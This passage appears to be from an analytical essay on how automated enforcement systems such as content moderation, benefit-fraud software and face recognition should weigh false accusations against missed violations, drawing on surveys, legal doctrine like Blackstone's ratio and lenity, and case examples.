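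Outsiders often cannot tell whether a platform's decision was automated. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to state this for each decision. Trujillo and colleagues found that X marked nearly all of its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but recorded no decisions as fully automated in the EU's database.

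Comparing Queensland's cameras, Michigan's records and TikTok's videos cannot establish how much human review reduces errors, because the systems differ in too many other respects. An operator could measure the effect by sending a random tenth of its flags to reviewers before acting on them, punishing the rest as usual, and having a separate team investigate a sample from each group.

### What case reports leave out

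The best-known failures mostly come from faults that someone could have fixed, but this doesn't show that most errors do. A bug can affect thousands of people in the same way within days. They compare notes, journalists notice, and the company can find the cause and announce a fix. An irreducible error affects one person, who looks guilty on the available evidence and may never convince anyone otherwise.

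The reports appear to leave out many errors. Discord's mistaken bans of about 8,400 accounts made news around the world. Meta estimates that it made about 53 million wrongful removals in one quarter of ordinary operation, more than 6,000 times as many, though losing a post is usually much less serious than losing an account. Nobody outside Meta knows how many of those removals resulted from overlap, disagreement about the rule or a model that could have been better.

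Case reports also seldom include the number of people a system judged correctly. Discord's 8,400 mistaken bans would be a small share of the total if its matching had also caught a million offenders over the same months, but nearly all of it if the matching had caught only a hundred. The operator usually explains the cause of the errors, and has a reason to blame a bug that has since been fixed rather than admit that the method will keep accusing innocent people.

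Missed violations receive even less attention, because the person who broke the rule has no reason to complain and the victim may not know about it. Hate speech is a partial exception, since its targets can report it. In one year, Appeals Centre Europe decided against the platform in more than a thousand disputes over hate speech that users had reported and the platform had left up, or 70% of such disputes. These cases came from people who knew of the Centre and wrote to it.

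## How the public and legal theorists weigh the two errors

Every threshold implies a view of how many missed violations are as bad as one false accusation. Blackstone put the number at ten for criminal courts. Johnson (2016) observes in *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* that nobody insists on exactly ten and that lawyers quote the number to express a general preference for acquitting the guilty over convicting the innocent. Surveys suggest that much of the public does not share this preference.

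### What people say about courts

Since 1985 the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has periodically asked whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or to let a guilty one go free. Of those who chose one, 74% said that convicting the innocent was worse. Garrett and Mitchell (2023), in *Error Aversions and Due Process*, objected that people who consider the errors equal could not say so. In seven studies with samples resembling the adult population, they asked more than 12,000 Americans which error at a trial does more harm to society, and let them answer that both are equally bad.

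| Options offered | False conviction worse | Equally bad | False acquittal worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two (General Social Survey) | 74% | not offered | 26% |
| Three | 25% | 61% | 14% |
| Five, including "much" and "somewhat" more harmful | 20% | 63% | 17% |

A middle option also attracts people who have only a slight preference or would rather not think about the question. In an earlier study by the same researchers, 689 people separately rated how serious each error was on a scale from 1 to 6. Just under half gave both errors the same rating, and the average ratings were 5.78 for convicting the innocent and 5.10 for failing to convict the guilty. Many people may therefore slightly favour protecting the innocent, but few seem to favour it as strongly as Blackstone did.

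Garrett and Mitchell also asked people to divide 100 wrong verdicts a year between the two errors. Blackstone's ratio would give about 9 false convictions and 91 false acquittals. The average answer was 39 and 61, and the most common was 50 and 50. These answers don't show how much worse people consider one error than the other. Because the total is fixed, anyone who thinks a false conviction is even slightly worse should choose no false convictions, and anyone who thinks the errors are equally bad should be indifferent between all the splits. People who chose a split such as 39 and 61 more likely felt that neither side should bear all the mistakes.

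These attitudes correlate with verdicts. In a mock trial where everyone received the same evidence, 58% of those most worried about false acquittals voted to convict, compared with 25% of those most worried about false convictions. Reminding people of Blackstone's ten-to-one principle may not change this. According to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent*, a defence lawyer's appeal to the principle in a fictional burglary trial has so far failed to sway jurors inclined to convict.

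*Wrongful convictions and the Blackstone ratio* (de Keijser, de Lange and van Wilsem, 2014) found in a Dutch experiment that people's preferred balance between the two errors also varied with the seriousness of the offence, while information about the consequences of each error had no significant effect. *To Convict an Innocent or to Let a Guilty Person Go Free* (Uhl, 2023) reports that the Dutch respondents would acquit considerably fewer guilty people to save one innocent person when the crime was more serious. That makes sense if they were thinking about future victims, but a wrongly convicted person also receives a heavier sentence when the crime is serious.

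People's views of the two errors can also change when they imagine suffering the consequences themselves. Uhl describes a survey by Scurich in which 85% of participants at first considered a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal. Scurich then asked whether they would rather spend a day in prison for something they had not done or be assaulted by someone a court had wrongly acquitted. About a quarter changed their preference, and the share more averse to the wrongful conviction fell to 75%.

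Timing may have an even larger effect. Rude and Shaddy (2024), in *People Endorse Harsher Policies in Principle Than in Practice*, described penalties for poor work, unsafe driving and wasting water, and asked which mistake the people in charge should address. When the mistakes had not yet happened, 53% of answers prioritized offenders who would escape punishment. When the mistakes had already happened, only 13% did, and the rest prioritized people punished by mistake. Users who approve of a strict threshold before a platform introduces it may therefore stop supporting it after the first wrongful bans.

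### What people say about automated decisions

In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, Bansak and Paulson (2024) showed about 9,000 Americans pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, with invented error rates, and asked them to choose one from each pair. The decision-makers would decide which defendants to jail before trial in one scenario and which loan applicants to refuse in the other.

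| Improvement of one percentage point | Rise in the chance of being chosen, jail | Rise in the chance of being chosen, loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer crimes after mistaken release, or fewer loan defaults | 1.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Fewer people mistakenly jailed or refused, among both white and minority people | 1.4 points | 6.2 points |

Respondents gave wrongful detention and wrongful refusal about 1.3 to 1.4 times the weight of the opposite error. This ratio is far below ten, but it compares percentage points rather than numbers of people. If one percentage point of wrongful detention covered twice as many people as one point of crime, the weight per person would be half as large. When the error rates were equal, respondents on average preferred a human to an algorithm.

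In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation* (2023), Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues gave 2,564 Americans 16 cases each. Depending on the topic, respondents chose to remove the posts in 58% to 71% of cases but to suspend the account in only 35% to 51%. A repeated offence raised the chance of suspension by 17 percentage points and the chance of removal by only 4. People seem to want stronger grounds for punishing an author than for taking down a post. But the researchers told respondents that every post was false or misleading, so the answers do not show how many legitimate posts people would accept removing by mistake in order to catch the false or misleading ones.

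In *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) designs an experiment that addresses that trade-off more directly. About 2,200 British adults would choose between tools that help social workers screen reports about children. Without a tool, out of every 100 children referred, social workers miss 10 who are at risk and wrongly investigate 10 who are safe. Each tool reduces the two numbers by different amounts. Because both errors are counts of children out of the same 100, the choices would imply how many wrongly investigated children people would accept to avoid missing one at risk, which is the ratio an enforcer needs.

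### What stated preferences can settle

An operator can use a survey to gauge whether people are likely to accept a policy, and the mock trials suggest that it can also help predict how reviewers will decide. But a survey is a poor source for the cost ratio itself. Someone who truly considered the two errors equally bad would convict anyone whose probability of guilt exceeded 50%, and probably few of the 61% who chose "equally bad" meant to endorse that.

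Respondents also never saw the consequences of their answers. In the numerical example with a million cases and a base rate of 1%, moving from a cost ratio of ten to equal costs catches about 2,750 more violations and falsely accuses about 1,130 more people. Showing respondents those totals, and then the story of one person from each group, might produce more considered answers.

Opinions about courts may not carry over to platforms either. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice points out that when a court convicts the wrong person of a real crime, the culprit goes free, so the error includes the harm of a false acquittal. When a platform mistakes a joke for a threat, there is usually no other culprit, and a ban is much milder than prison.

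Even a perfect survey could not show that a majority is entitled to impose the risk of false accusation on everyone else. People who rarely attract suspicion can favour a low threshold while facing little of that risk themselves.

### Whether a high probability is enough to punish

Suppose 1,000 people watch a rodeo, and 499 paid while 501 climbed over the fence. Nobody recorded who paid, and the organisers sue one spectator. In a civil case they only have to show that their claim is more likely than not, and the probability that this spectator did not pay is 50.1%. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who devised this gatecrasher case in 1977, pointed out that the organisers could win against all 1,000 in the same way, including the 499 who paid.

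If 990 people had climbed the fence, the probability that any one person in the crowd had done so would be 99%, well above the 91% that a cost ratio of ten requires. Many people would still object to holding someone liable merely for having been in the crowd.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, explained the objection by arguing that evidence against a person should have an appropriate causal connection to what that person did. If a witness saw the spectator climb the fence, the climbing caused the testimony. The proportion of gatecrashers in the crowd has no such connection to this spectator's conduct.

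In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) proposed a different test, which is whether the evidence is sensitive, meaning that it would probably have been different if the accusation were false. If the spectator had paid, the witness would probably not have reported a climb, but the crowd would still have consisted mostly of gatecrashers. They connected sensitivity to incentives. If organisers can sue anyone who attended, the threat of a lawsuit gives nobody a reason to pay, because paying does not protect a spectator from being sued.

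The table applies both tests to evidence that a classifier might use.

| Evidence | Does the violation cause it? | Would it probably be absent if the person were innocent? |
|---|---|---|
| The author belongs to a forum where most posts are threats | No | No |
| The post says "I'm going to kill you" | Yes, if the author meant to frighten someone | No, if the author often jokes this way |
| An essay gets a high score from an AI detector | The use of AI does, but not the breach of a rule | Usually, but not if the student writes like a language model |
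| A photograph matches a known illegal picture | Yes | Almost always |

A score based on a person's own words or pictures is therefore better evidence than the proportion of a crowd that broke a rule. But a classifier may also use details of the account, such as its stated country, as Meta's models do. An operator could test the effect of those details by changing them, keeping the post the same, and checking whether the verdict changes. If it does, the system is partly punishing the author for having an account that resembles others. The operator may still use such details to choose which posts to review.

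A false positive rate is an average over innocent people, while Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's sensitivity test concerns whether a particular person would have been flagged if innocent. A low rate therefore doesn't guarantee sensitivity, because a detector that wrongly flags one essay in a thousand may still flag nearly everything one honest student writes.

The main reply to both accounts is that all evidence is probabilistic. Frederick Schauer (2003) defends a version of this reply in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*. A court trusts a witness because people in similar conditions usually see correctly, which is also a generalisation about a group. Suppose that witnesses at the rodeo are right 80% of the time. A court that acted on their word against 100 people would wrongly punish 20, while a court that acted on the 99% statistic would wrongly punish one. Insisting on a witness therefore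 means accepting 19 more mistakes for the sake of a better kind of evidence.

The reply works against the idea that individual evidence is more certain, but it is weaker against the argument from incentives, because a person can avoid climbing a fence but cannot change what the rest of the crowd did. Enforcement can fail because it is inaccurate or because it is not connected to the person's conduct. Vagle's *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* describes the case of Angela Lipps, whom officers arrested in Tennessee in July 2025 after face recognition software linked her to bank fraud in North Dakota. She spent more than five months in jail although she could prove that she had been in Tennessee at the time of the fraud.

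A face match is weaker evidence against one person than it looks, because this software searches billions of photographs. If it wrongly matched one face in a million, a search of a billion different faces would return about 1,000 innocent people and at most one culprit. Checking where Lipps had been would have given the police evidence based on her own actions.

### When the doubt is about the rule

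A standard of proof deals with doubt about facts. Under a separate principle called lenity, courts resolve doubt about what a criminal law means in favour of the accused. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction for transporting a stolen aeroplane because the law on stolen "motor vehicles" did not clearly cover aircraft.

The related objection of fair notice concerns laws too vague for people to follow. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that threatened contractors with punishment unless they paid the "current rate" of wages in their locality. Wages varied, and nobody could say where a locality ended. Vague laws also let officials choose whom to punish. A classifier can create an unusual version of the notice problem by drawing an exact line that outsiders cannot see, which leaves users with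 no idea what to avoid.

These principles bind governments, not private platforms, but the reason behind them applies to both. If trained moderators who know the facts disagree about whether a song lyric breaks a rule, its author could hardly have known whether it did. This is an argument for treating a contested label as no violation, but only when the disagreement is about what the rule means. If everyone agrees that a post is a threat when serious and harmless when not, the doubt is about the author's intent, and the ordinary threshold deals with it.

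Courts do not treat every disagreement as a reason for lenity. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the justices split five to four in holding that "carries a firearm" can include having one in the glove compartment of a car. The majority refused to apply lenity because it did not consider the ambiguity grievous enough. An operator would likewise have to decide how much disagreement justifies lenity. Suppose it suspends an author only if five trained reviewers all find a violation. If 60% of reviewers would find a violation in a post, its author has an 8% chance of suspension. If 95% would, the author still has a 23% chance of avoiding suspension.

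The most serious objection to lenity is that it leaves victims unprotected. Reviewers disagree about some insults because most of them do not belong to the targeted group and miss the meaning. A harasser who learns that disputed posts go unpunished can also write posts just ambiguous enough to be disputed. The target suffers the same harm whether or not moderators agree on the wording of the rule.

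Treating the post separately from its author answers much of this objection. Fair notice protects people from punishment for something they could not have known was forbidden. They have a weaker claim to keep the post online once someone with authority has decided that it breaks the rule. The platform can remove the post, leave the account alone and publish the decision, so that anyone who later writes something similar has had notice. Respondents in the study by Kozyreva and colleagues made a similar distinction. They removed first offences almost as readily as repeated ones but were much more reluctant to suspend the account. The first victim is still not fully protected, and an author who meant no harm still loses a post.

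### Total cost, a cap on risk, or individual judgment

One view holds that an enforcer should minimise the total harm from both errors. A person who receives a real death threat matters as much as a person whom the platform wrongly bans, even though only the second can point to the decision that caused the harm. Refusing to use an imperfect program does not avoid errors. Allegheny County (2019), in an ethical analysis of a tool for screening reports of child abuse, stresses that such tools err at every threshold, but that staff made the same decisions by other means before the tool and would do so without it. The tool's errors should therefore be compared with the errors of those other means.

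Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, criticises the usual defence of Blackstone's principle for counting only the harm in individual cases. Epps argues that, once its effects on the whole system are included, the principle helps innocent defendants less than people assume and might even leave them worse off. Kaplow's argument about deterrence also depends on effects beyond the individual case. But the total-cost view allows an enforcer to ruin an innocent person's life whenever enough other people each gain a little.

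A cap on each innocent person's risk rules this out. The best defence of such a cap is the distinction between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Uhl summarises Halvorsen's argument that a state which punishes an innocent person inflicts the injustice itself, while a state which acquits a violent offender is only indirectly responsible for what the offender does next.

On a platform the distinction is less clear, because an operator whose software recommends a threatening post to a million people is more than a bystander. Capping the risk from each system separately can also leave a person with a substantial total risk. Someone subject to 50 independent systems, each with a yearly risk of one in 10,000, has about a 0.5% chance of at least one false accusation a year. The cap would have to cover the combined risk, which no single operator controls.

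Others reject any serious automated sanction unless a person has considered the individual case. On this view, an enforcer owes the accused more than accuracy. Narayanan notes the argument that jailing people for predicted crimes fails to respect them as responsible agents, and attributes many of the harms of automated decisions to a lack of explanations and appeals. Someone who could lose an income or an account should be able to say "that was a quotation" to a person with the power to act on it.

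But human involvement can be a formality. People were involved between the face match and Lipps's arrest, and Vagle argues that users tend to defer to such software instead of exercising their own judgment. Gilman (2026) argues in *Code and Consequences* that hearings are of little use when nobody can find out how the software reached its result, and that successful challenges bring a remedy only years after the harm.

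The views can conflict when a program makes fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose a program bans 1,000 people, 10 of them wrongly, while moderators working alone would also ban 1,000, but 50 of them wrongly. The program is better if the aim is to minimise the total harm from both kinds of error. A cap on the share of innocent users who are banned also allows the program, if 10 wrongful bans are few enough to stay under it. The demand for individual judgment seems to favour the moderators, even though they would wrongly ban 40 more people. But the operator can avoid those extra wrongful bans by letting moderators cancel the program's bans but not add any. There would then be at most 10 wrongful bans, provided the operator does not lower the program's threshold for banning in the belief that moderators will catch the extra mistakes. Some violators, however, will persuade moderators to cancel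 their bans.

For serious sanctions, a cap combined with this kind of veto seems the best of these arrangements, because it protects innocent people even if nobody can agree on a cost ratio. Minimising total cost is reasonable for hiding a post for a few hours, where an error is small and reversible. Victims have the strongest complaint against combining a cap with a veto. *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2018) warns that unlimited protection for the accused can make it harder to convict the guilty. An operator that adopts a strict cap on bans therefore has more reason to remove posts quickly and offer targets other protection, such as blocking a sender.

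### Who should set the ratio

An operator that follows its own interests will usually weigh the two errors in the wrong ratio. Suppose that a wrongful ban does harm of 10 to the user but costs the platform only 0.5 in lost business, while a missed violation does harm of 1 to both the platform and society. The best threshold for the platform is then 33%, instead of the 91% that would account for the harm to the user. In the example with a base rate of 1%, the platform would falsely accuse about 2,520 people instead of 72.

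Some operators profit from false accusations. Gilman reports that Michigan's software wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of benefit fraud, and that the state demanded repayment with penalties of 400%. More than a thousand of the accused declared bankruptcy. If an agency keeps the money it collects from innocent people, a false accusation has a negative cost on its books, and under the formula for the threshold the agency minimizes its costs by accusing everyone.

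Making the operator pay compensation can correct this, but only if the errors are discovered. The platform would have to pay 9.5 for each wrongful ban to raise its cost from 0.5 to 10. If only half of the victims prove their innocence, the same payment raises its average cost to 5.25 and its threshold to 84%. The payment would have to be 19 to bring the threshold back to 91%.

The other approach is to take the decision away from the operator. *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content*, a Reuters Institute report, bases that finding on a 2024 survey of eight countries. The preference is reasonable, because a government that controls moderation can use it against critics. But a public body can limit the rate of wrongful bans without deciding which posts are wrong, much as a regulator can limit a factory's emissions without running the factory.

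People who have been falsely accused and people harmed by missed violations should both help set that limit, since each group knows a harm that the other may underestimate. Elected representatives would then have to answer for the choice, though experience suggests that they may act late. Narayanan recalls that the Dutch cabinet resigned in 2021 over false accusations of welfare fraud, after an automated system was used during the 2010s. Regular outside checks on the limit would at least reveal the errors while the operator can still correct them.
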